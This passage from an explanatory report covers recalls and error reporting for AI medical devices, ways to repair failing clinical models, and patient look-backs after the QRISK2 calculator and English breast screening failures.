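Report counts also vary with the method. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports about 36 AI devices, roughly half as many reports as Babic and colleagues found. Researchers often have to match reports to devices by name, and the two groups started with different lists of devices.

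### How often manufacturers recall AI devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3%). Their research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, reports 182 recall events because it counts each pairing of a recall number with a device. One recall covering five devices would count as five events.

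Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 events to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to delayed or lost functions, 14 to physical hazards and 13 to biochemical hazards. These categories describe the whole device, so a measurement error could come from a faulty sensor as well as from the AI. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that had begun more than three years earlier.

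The most widely quoted result is that 79 of the 182 events (43.4%) occurred within a year of FDA clearance. Lee and colleagues call this about double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k). This route generally lets a manufacturer sell a device similar to one already on the market without testing it in new patients. Lee and colleagues had no comparison group of their own and took the comparison rate from an earlier study of devices cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017.

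The 43.4% figure is the share of recalls that came early, not the share of devices recalled. Only 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall within a year, and 8.2% had one within five years. Reuters nonetheless described the result as twice the recall rate of other devices.

The share of early recalls also depends on how long researchers follow the devices. Suppose manufacturers recall 10 of 100 devices over ten years, two of them in the first year. The share of early recalls is 20%, but it would have been 50% if researchers had stopped after two years and four recalls. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the FDA's list of AI devices grew from fewer than 700 in 2023 to 1,247 by August 2025. Many of the 950 devices were therefore too new to have had a late recall, which probably explains some of the difference.

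Ren and colleagues found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled, counting each recalled device once. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and a quarter of the recalls came within 263 days. Among the recalled devices, 12 had reports or notices about how people used them, 11 about software and 10 about wrong or unexpected output. A device could fall into more than one group, and the reported problem was not necessarily the reason for the recall.

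Products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software sold on its own. This may be because hardware adds parts that can break, because manufacturers can fix software faults with a routine update instead of a recall, or both. Lee and colleagues left out updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, and a study cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin found that 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received at least one new software version.

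Both studies linked recalls to weak evidence before sale. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty. Testing may reveal faults before sale, but manufacturers who test thoroughly may also be more careful in other ways.

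Of the 43 recalled devices in the later study, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching European safety notice. Some manufacturers may have found the faults themselves, and some reports may have used a different product name. Either way, a hospital that searched only for reports would have found no warning for about half of the devices that manufacturers later recalled.

### Voluntary reporting networks

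Voluntary networks can accept reports that fall outside device law. ECRI, a US nonprofit that studies patient safety, has collected reports of problems with medical technology since 1972. In August 2026, it added a way to report suspected AI errors, including those that staff caught before they reached a patient. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they warn manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

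This addresses two of the obstacles described earlier. A doctor can report a note-writing tool without knowing whether the law treats it as a device, and report a suspicion without proving that the AI was at fault. The reply also gives staff a reason to report again. However, ECRI depends on people noticing the error, and it can issue recommendations but cannot order a recall.

ECRI surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Respondents encountered note-writing tools more often than any other kind of AI (37%). These figures count respondents rather than errors, so they do not show how often AI is wrong. But the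 large unsure group suggests that failure to recognize errors may often be an obstacle to reporting, since safety staff who can't tell whether an error has occurred are unlikely to report one.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, also relies on voluntary reports. On 17 September 2025, it published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and research group (CHAI, 2025). According to National Law Review, it advises hospitals to treat AI safety problems like other patient safety incidents. Hospitals should remove identifying details from reports of near misses, unsafe recommendations and poor performance, then send them to existing bodies such as patient safety organizations, which collect confidential reports from many hospitals. Hospitals can also contribute to a CHAI registry that combines anonymous reports.

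Removing identifying details may make hospitals more willing to report, but it can hide what the cases have in common. If ten hospitals reported missed bleeds after the same scanner upgrade, an analyst would need the scanner's model, its software version and the date to connect the reports. A registry can collect these details without the hospital's name.

### Whether reporting should be mandatory

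The main argument for mandatory reporting is that voluntary reporting misses too much. Of the 266 FDA reports about machine-learning devices, 14 were voluntary. A hospital that reports an error spends staff time and risks a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to other hospitals, so even a conscientious hospital may delay reporting. A vendor that reports more honestly than its competitors can also look less safe than they do, and a legal duty to report would remove that disadvantage.

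Babic and colleagues want to change both what manufacturers report and how much. Manufacturers would tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a model's training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it. They would also check whether the model gives similar patients similar results. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming evidence. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues for surveillance like that for drugs, whose side effects regulators keep tracking after approval.

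The most immediate objection is the burden on hospitals. According to *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a summary by the law firm Katten, the guidance keeps reporting voluntary to avoid new regulatory burdens. A small hospital may have nobody with the time or training to investigate an AI error. Monitoring takes more work than reporting because it also requires reference results, which a small service may need years to collect. The objection is weaker if the duty falls on manufacturers, who could pool results from all their customers.

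A duty to report every error could also bury the serious ones. Suppose 500 hospitals use a sepsis model, and each gets ten false alerts a day:

500 × 10 × 365 = 1,825,000 reports a year

Nobody could investigate that many reports, and most would be about false alerts that the hospital expected when it chose the threshold. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters the agency was already struggling to keep up with applications for AI devices after losing key staff. The US health department said it was trying to increase capacity.

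If each hospital instead sent a quarterly summary of how many patients the model had scored, how many alerts it had produced and how many sepsis cases it had missed, regulators would receive 2,000 reports a year. These would show how often the model was used, which MAUDE does not, and a computer could compare hospitals and flag any whose results had changed. Staff would still need to report serious injuries individually, because a rare but dangerous error might barely change a quarterly total.

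Liability is harder to resolve. US law keeps much of what a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization out of court, but this protection generally does not cover records that another law requires the hospital to submit. A mandatory reporting system without its own protection could therefore make hospitals more cautious about what they write down, or even about looking for errors. Too much protection, however, might prevent injured patients from finding out what happened to them. One compromise would protect the hospital's analysis of an error but let patients see the facts in their own records.

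It is also uncertain how much harm mandatory reporting would prevent. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that evidence that any governance process reduces harm to patients is limited. If some regions introduced a reporting duty before others, researchers could compare how soon hospitals learned of the same fault with and without it. They would have to measure the delay from the start of each failure, because the number of reports would rise under a new duty even if no hospital was warned sooner.

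## Correcting a failure and finding the patients it affected

A hospital that learns of a failure, from its own staff or from a report elsewhere, has to fix the system and find the patients the failure has already affected. Finding them can take much longer. In 2016, an English software company repaired a faulty heart-risk calculator about two months after identifying the fault, but doctors had until October 2017 to start treating the patients whose risk it had miscalculated.

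### From detection to repair

At the methotrexate hospital, the work might go like this:

1. **Confirm the failure.** An analyst creates a fictional patient who is overdue for a blood count and sees that no reminder appears.
2. **Decide whether to switch the system off.** A reminder that has stopped appearing does no further harm by staying on, so this takes a minute.
3. **Start the manual fallback.** The pharmacy prints a daily list of patients on methotrexate, and clinic nurses check when each last had a blood count.
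4. **Preserve the evidence.** The analyst copies the rule, its change history, the drug list and the alert logs.
5. **Find the cause.** The analyst finds the old drug code in the rule.
6. **Repair the rule.** The analyst adds the new code and keeps the old one, which some patients' records still contain.
7. **Test the repair.** The team tries fictional patients with each code, and others who should get no reminder.
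8. **Restore the system.** The rule goes live, and staff watch its daily count for several weeks.
9. **Search past records.** Staff list the patients who missed a reminder.
10. **Tell the patients.** Doctors call in those who still need the test.

The fallback comes early because finding the cause may take weeks. The search for affected patients can also start before the repair. On the day the failure is detected, the pharmacy could list every methotrexate patient without a recent blood count. The 12 people at risk of serious injury should not have to wait for the repair.

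Staff may be tempted to skip the fourth step because the quickest repair is to edit the faulty rule. That edit can erase the evidence of what the rule used to do. For an AI model, the evidence includes the version number, the threshold, and the stored inputs and outputs. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital has to ask the vendor to keep a copy before replacing it.

### Whether to switch the system off

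Switching a faulty system off also removes whatever benefit it still provides. Suppose a hospital uses a calculator for 200 drug doses a day and discovers that it gives the wrong dose to patients with kidney disease, who account for 10 of the 200. Doctors who work out doses by hand make a mistake in 3% of them. If the calculator is right for everyone else, the choices are:

| Decision | Wrong doses per day |
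|---|---|
| Leave the calculator on | 10 |
| Switch it off for everyone | 200 × 3% = 6 |
| Switch it off only for patients with kidney disease | 10 × 3% = 0.3 |

Switching the calculator off for everyone is better than leaving it on, but switching it off only for the affected group is far better than either. If only two patients a day had kidney disease, though, leaving it on would cause two wrong doses and switching it off for everyone would cause six. If all errors are equally harmful, these two options break even when the calculator's error rate equals the doctors', here 3%. If the calculator's wrong doses were ten times too high and the doctors' errors were mostly small, switching it off for everyone would make sense at a much lower error rate.

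On the first day, the hospital may not know which patients are affected. If the fault could affect between 1% and 10% of the 200 daily doses, leaving the calculator on would cause 2 to 20 wrong doses a day, compared with 6 if doctors calculate by hand. Switching it off until someone finds the cause avoids the risk of 20 wrong doses a day. The hospital also needs enough staff for the manual work, because doctors who suddenly have 200 extra calculations a day may get more than the usual 3% wrong.

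Spurious alerts can make it easier to decide to turn off a model. Guan and colleagues report that the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated a sepsis model in April 2020, after the pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients and the model began producing spurious alerts.

A vendor may prefer to leave a system on with a warning. Family doctors' leaders said in Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy in the heart-risk calculator for some months before the company behind it disabled it in May 2016. Such a warning is a weak safeguard because the doctor can't tell which scores to distrust. The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), eventually directed the company to disable the tool. Doctors lost little, since an accurate version was available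 online, although they had to enter the patient's details themselves.

### Repairing an AI model

A programmer can correct a wrong code in a rule, but an AI model has no single line to edit. The main repairs change different parts of the system:

| Repair | What changes | When it fits | New silent failure it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The hospital returns to an earlier version | An update caused the failure | The old version misreads data in a newer format |
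| New threshold | The score at which the model flags a patient | The model ranks patients well but flags too many or too few | A higher threshold leaves out some sick patients |
| Recalibration | The probability that the model reports | The model ranks patients well but its probabilities are wrong | A correction based on the average leaves one group's risk too low |
| Retraining | The model itself | The model no longer ranks patients well | The new model gets worse at recognising rare diseases |

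Rollback is usually the fastest repair, but it requires a working copy of the old version. It does not fix a failure caused by a change in the patients or the scanners rather than the model.

Recalibration and a new threshold can have the same effect on who gets flagged. Take the earlier example of a model trained where 10% of patients develop sepsis and used where 20% do. If only the rate of sepsis differs, the hospital can correct each probability through its odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability:

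correction = (0.2 ÷ 0.8) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 2.25

A patient with a score of 15% has odds of 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 0.176. Multiplying the odds by 2.25 gives 0.397, or a probability of about 28%, which puts the patient above the hospital's 20% threshold for action. Lowering the threshold to 10% without correcting the scores would flag the same patients, but the screen would still show 15%, and a doctor reading it would underestimate the patient's risk.

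Neither repair helps if the model has started to rank sick patients below healthy ones. The hospital or vendor then has to retrain the model on newer cases or fine-tune it, which means adjusting the existing model with a smaller set of local data. Retraining is slow because it needs reliable reference results and new testing, and it is often unnecessary. Guan and colleagues cite a comparison of five ways to update a clinical model, in which simple recalibration often worked as well as more complex methods. They also cite a study in which only major changes called for full retraining.

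Retraining can also fail silently. A model that learns from recent patients may lose accuracy on diseases that were rare among them, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Overall accuracy may still rise, which hides the loss. The model's own alerts may also have influenced the new training data. If doctors treat flagged patients early and they recover, the next version may learn from their records that such patients were never at risk. Guan and colleagues cite a study of hospital records in which repeated updates could increase false positives even while the AUROC seemed stable. Retraining on the full history was more reliable than updating with recent data alone.

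A successful repair can stop working when other software changes. In Grampian, the vendor fixed the mammography model by setting a separate threshold for each of the two versions of the scanners' software. A third version might need another threshold, and nothing on the screen would show that the existing two no longer fitted. Staff therefore have to record the assumptions behind each repair, and test it on cases the software got right before the repair as well as those it got wrong.

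### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an AI device may have to apply to the FDA again, which can delay a repair. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get certain changes approved in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again.

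Suppose the manufacturer of a mammography model has a plan for resetting its threshold whenever a scanner's software changes. The plan might require a test on 2,000 recent examinations and forbid any new threshold that lowers sensitivity below 88%. If an upgrade tripled the recall rate, the manufacturer could release a new threshold as soon as that threshold passed the test. Without a plan, the manufacturer might first have to establish whether the change needed a new application and, if so, wait for a decision.

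A plan can't cover every possible repair. The FDA recommends that a plan list a limited number of specific changes (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*), and some changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Silent failures often have causes that nobody foresaw, so the right repair may not be in the plan. Approval of a plan also doesn't show that an update works at a particular hospital. If plans lead manufacturers to update more often, hospitals will have to check their models more often too.

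### The heart-risk calculator

After a repair, staff still have to find the patients who received wrong results. QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and doctors in England use it to decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. The company TPP built it into SystmOne, a record system for general practices. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) attributes wrong scores in SystmOne to missing clinical codes and to errors in translating QRISK2's codes into those SystmOne used. The calculator was wrong only when the software filled in the form from the patient's record. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details got correct scores.

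Some of the errors dated from 2009, about seven years before TPP identified them in April 2016. The doctors' accounts of earlier pop-up warnings suggest that someone may have suspected a problem before then. TPP had a repaired version working by 9 June.

The estimated number of patients grew as the search went further back. In May, Pulse reported that practices were receiving lists of about 20 patients per partner, covering only scores since October 2015. In June, TPP put the total at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices. By early 2017, the figure was closer to 300,000, according to Pulse.

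To trace these patients, TPP recalculated their scores with the repaired tool and gave each practice a report. NHS England's letter to practices, reprinted in Pulse's *In full*, suggested reviewing them in this order:

1. Patients not on statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, or who had a condition that called for statins whatever their score
2. Patients not on statins whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%
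3. Patients on statins whose score had fallen from 10% or more to below 10%
4. Patients with untreated high blood pressure whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more

This order puts the people who could benefit most from treatment ahead of those who may have taken a drug they did not need. A national data agency traced patients who had moved to practices with other software and sent both scores to their new doctors.

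The reports could not show how wrong each original score had been. TPP used patients' current data, so a higher score might reflect the coding error or just that the patient was several years older. To isolate the error, TPP would have had to run the repaired calculator on each record as it stood on the original date. Current scores were more useful for deciding on treatment, but they were hard to interpret for patients already on statins. The drugs had lowered their cholesterol, so a low score might mean either that they had never needed treatment or that the treatment was working. NHS England advised doctors to tell these patients that nobody knew their true untreated score, and to let them choose between continuing the drug and trying a period without it.

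In a calmer message to the public, MHRA (2016) called the overall risk low and told patients to keep taking their medicines and raise any questions at their next routine appointment. Doctors were to contact patients whose scores were wrong.

Half of practices had not begun their reviews when Pulse asked in June 2016. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) then offered practices £6.50 for each patient, or about £1.95 million for 300,000 people, funded by TPP. Practices had to review the records by 31 May 2017 and start any treatment by 31 October. A patient whose risk the calculator got wrong in 2009 could therefore have waited eight years for a statin.

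### The breast screening invitations

The estimates rose in the heart-risk case, where the fault was real, but fell in the breast screening case because officials had misunderstood the failure. On 2 May 2018, Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, told Parliament that since 2009 a computer algorithm had failed to invite an estimated 450,000 women in England, aged 68 to 71, to their final breast screening. Cancer Research UK's *450000 women missed out on breast screening appointments due to computer error* (2018) gave the best estimate at the time as 135 to 270 women whose lives had been shortened.

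The government appointed independent chairs to investigate, and the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) concluded that the software had broadly worked as its designers intended. Since the late 1980s, the programme had invited women every three years by year of birth. A woman invited in the year she turned 68 would next have been due in the year she turned 71, so the system treated that screening as her last. In November 2013, officials wrote a new specification that required screening to continue until a woman reached 71. The chairs believed this wording was a mistake. Nobody changed the software to match it or told the screening units to change what they did.

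A screening unit in the West Midlands noticed in March 2017 that the software used only a woman's year of birth. The supplier, Hitachi, replied that the software was working as set up. Public Health England (PHE), the agency that oversaw much of the programme, found the same pattern in national data and declared an incident in January 2018. PHE suspected that the cause was an algorithm that assigned women to AgeX, a trial of screening at younger and older ages. The trial's researchers told PHE that the algorithm matched the way the programme had always worked, and PHE's own quality specialist gave similar advice. PHE still treated the 2013 specification as the standard and applied it to women as far back as 2009.

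The count changed repeatedly:

| Date in 2018 | Women | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March | About 206,000 | Data from roughly 30% of screening centres |
| 2 May | 450,000 | Highest possible number, including women who had moved or died |
| By 18 May | 195,565 | Women PHE had contacted |
| 4 June | Up to 174,000 | Second announcement to Parliament |
| Later | About 122,000 | PHE's list after it removed about 74,000 women included by mistake |
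| December | About 5,000 | Women who missed an invitation under the programme's long-standing practice |

The 5,000 women missed their invitations because staff made errors in two complicated computer systems, or because the gaps between their screenings had gradually lengthened. These failures had no single starting date. If the women faced the same average risk as in the first estimate, one to three of them would have had their lives shortened, rather than 135 to 270.

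NHS Digital, the national data agency, had traced the women by their ages and past screening records. PHE's letters told them they might have missed their final screening. Women under 72 received an appointment, while older women could phone a helpline to ask for one. The screening units heard about the problem only on the day of the announcement, and their lists of women to screen arrived at different times over at least two weeks. They still offered every woman a screening quickly.

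The chairs calculated that about 129,000 of the 196,000 letters were wrong. They went to the 74,000 women who were on the list by mistake and to about 55,000 whose last invitation was due before the 2013 specification existed. Another 62,000 women had missed a screening only if that specification counted as policy, which the chairs considered debatable. The National Audit Office (2019) also records the dispute over the ages at which screening should stop. Healthcare IT News' *IT error wrongly attributed to breast screening incident in England, review finds* reports the chairs' view that the main failing was the lack of a sufficiently specific policy.

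PHE had checked what the software did without first establishing what it was supposed to do. An analyst could make the same mistake with an alert by comparing its rule with a guideline the hospital never adopted. Confirming a failure therefore requires comparing the current output with the original design.

### Re-reading one clinician's work

In a look-back on a clinician's work, the cases to review are easier to find. If a hospital learns that a radiologist has missed several cancers, it can list every scan he reported, because his name is on each report. Finding the errors is much harder, because another radiologist has to look at each scan, whereas TPP could recalculate hundreds of thousands of scores by computer.

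Suppose the radiologist reported 20,000 scans in two years, and each takes five minutes to re-read:

20,000 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,667 hours

Four colleagues who each spared ten hours a week would need about ten months. At the same five minutes per patient, checking the 300,000 people in the heart-risk case by hand would have taken 25,000 hours.

The hospital can start with a sample to find out whether it needs a full review. It might mix 500 of the radiologist's scans with 500 read by his colleagues and remove the radiologists' names, so that the re-readers don't look harder at his work. If they found important misses in 30 of his scans and 10 of the others, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The hospital needs the colleagues' scans for comparison because every radiologist misses something, and without them it might blame him for an ordinary error rate.

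How far back to re-read is also less clear, because a radiologist's eyesight or concentration may decline over years, whereas a change log may show the day a rule broke. The hospital could re-read his latest six months of scans first and work backwards until his error rate matched his colleagues'. It could also start with scans where a miss would matter most and treatment is still possible, such as chest scans of patients who have had no later imaging.

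Radiology is unusually easy to review because the images are stored. An operation may leave only the surgeon's own note, and a physical examination may leave one line, so the hospital may have to call patients in and examine them again to check that work. Software can be harder to review than a radiologist's work if nobody saved its inputs, because staff then cannot reconstruct what it should have displayed. Even when images are available, second readers in the double-reading experiment described earlier found only 38% of the missed cancers, so one clean re-reading doesn't rule out a missed cancer.

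### Who is responsible for the correction

When a hospital uses a vendor's software, neither the hospital nor the vendor can complete a correction alone. The vendor can change the code, but the hospital has the patients' records and the doctors who can treat those patients. In the heart-risk case, one company had developed the calculator and another had built it into the record system. A regulator had the calculator disabled, a national agency traced the patients who had moved, and family doctors did the reviews. Grant Ingrams, a doctors' representative, asked at the time who would be responsible if a patient had a stroke after their high risk had gone unidentified.

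Megan Prictor's *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* examines that question under Australian law. She imagines software that recommends a beta-blocker for a patient already taking a drug with the same effect, because the software's designer misunderstood how a drug database grouped the two drugs. The doctor prescribes it and the patient dies. Prictor thinks a court would probably find the doctor negligent, since decision support is meant to assist a doctor's judgement and is well known to make errors. A claim against the developer would be harder, because the family would first have to establish that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. The doctor could try to bring the developer into the case as a second defendant.

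This puts much of the legal risk on the doctor, who is the person least able to see the fault. Doctors can check a recommendation against the drug chart, but they can't inspect the code. The outcome may differ in other countries, and Prictor leaves out the liability of the hospital that employs the doctor.

Legal liability also doesn't determine who does the work after a failure. In the breast screening programme, three linked computer systems had different owners and suppliers, and no senior official was responsible for the whole. The chairs recommended a single body to oversee the systems if they stayed under separate owners, and the UK government accepted all their recommendations in its response to the *Independent Breast Screening Review*. A hospital can divide the work in its contract with the vendor. The vendor might agree to keep old versions and logs, report known faults within a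 day, supply a list of affected patients and pay for the reviews. The hospital would name the person who can switch the system off and the doctor in charge of contacting patients. Without such terms, staff may depend on the vendor even to find out which patients are affected, as they did with the unknown queue at Spokane.

### When a look-back may do more harm than good

A look-back can frighten people who were never at risk and lead to tests they don't need. In a survey of 2,496 women about the breast screening letters, many said they felt anxious, angry or let down, though a fifth said they had not been concerned. The respondents chose to take part, so the proportions may not apply to everyone who got a letter.

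The extra screening carried risks too. About 4% of women who attend are called back for further tests, so if 100,000 had accepted, about 4,000 would have had to attend another appointment and wait for the results. A 2012 panel under Michael Marmot estimated that for each death screening prevents, about three women are treated for a cancer that would never have threatened their lives. The AgeX trial was set up because there is little evidence on whether screening helps women over 70.

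The strongest reason to contact patients is that something can still be done for them. A person with an untreated 25% risk of a heart attack or stroke can start a statin. A hospital whose flu vaccine reminder failed two winters ago can no longer prevent the infections that followed, and would do better to make sure the same patients get this year's vaccine. Some patients would still want to know, particularly anyone who caught flu and became seriously ill. Keeping quiet because the news might upset people also protects the hospital's reputation, so someone with no stake in that reputation should review the decision.

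Staff can avoid many needless letters by checking the list before they send anything. Of the 196,000 women PHE contacted, 38% were on the list by mistake. A random sample of 50 records would have included about 19 of these mistakes, and reviewers who knew the correct criteria could have read all 50 records in a day or two.
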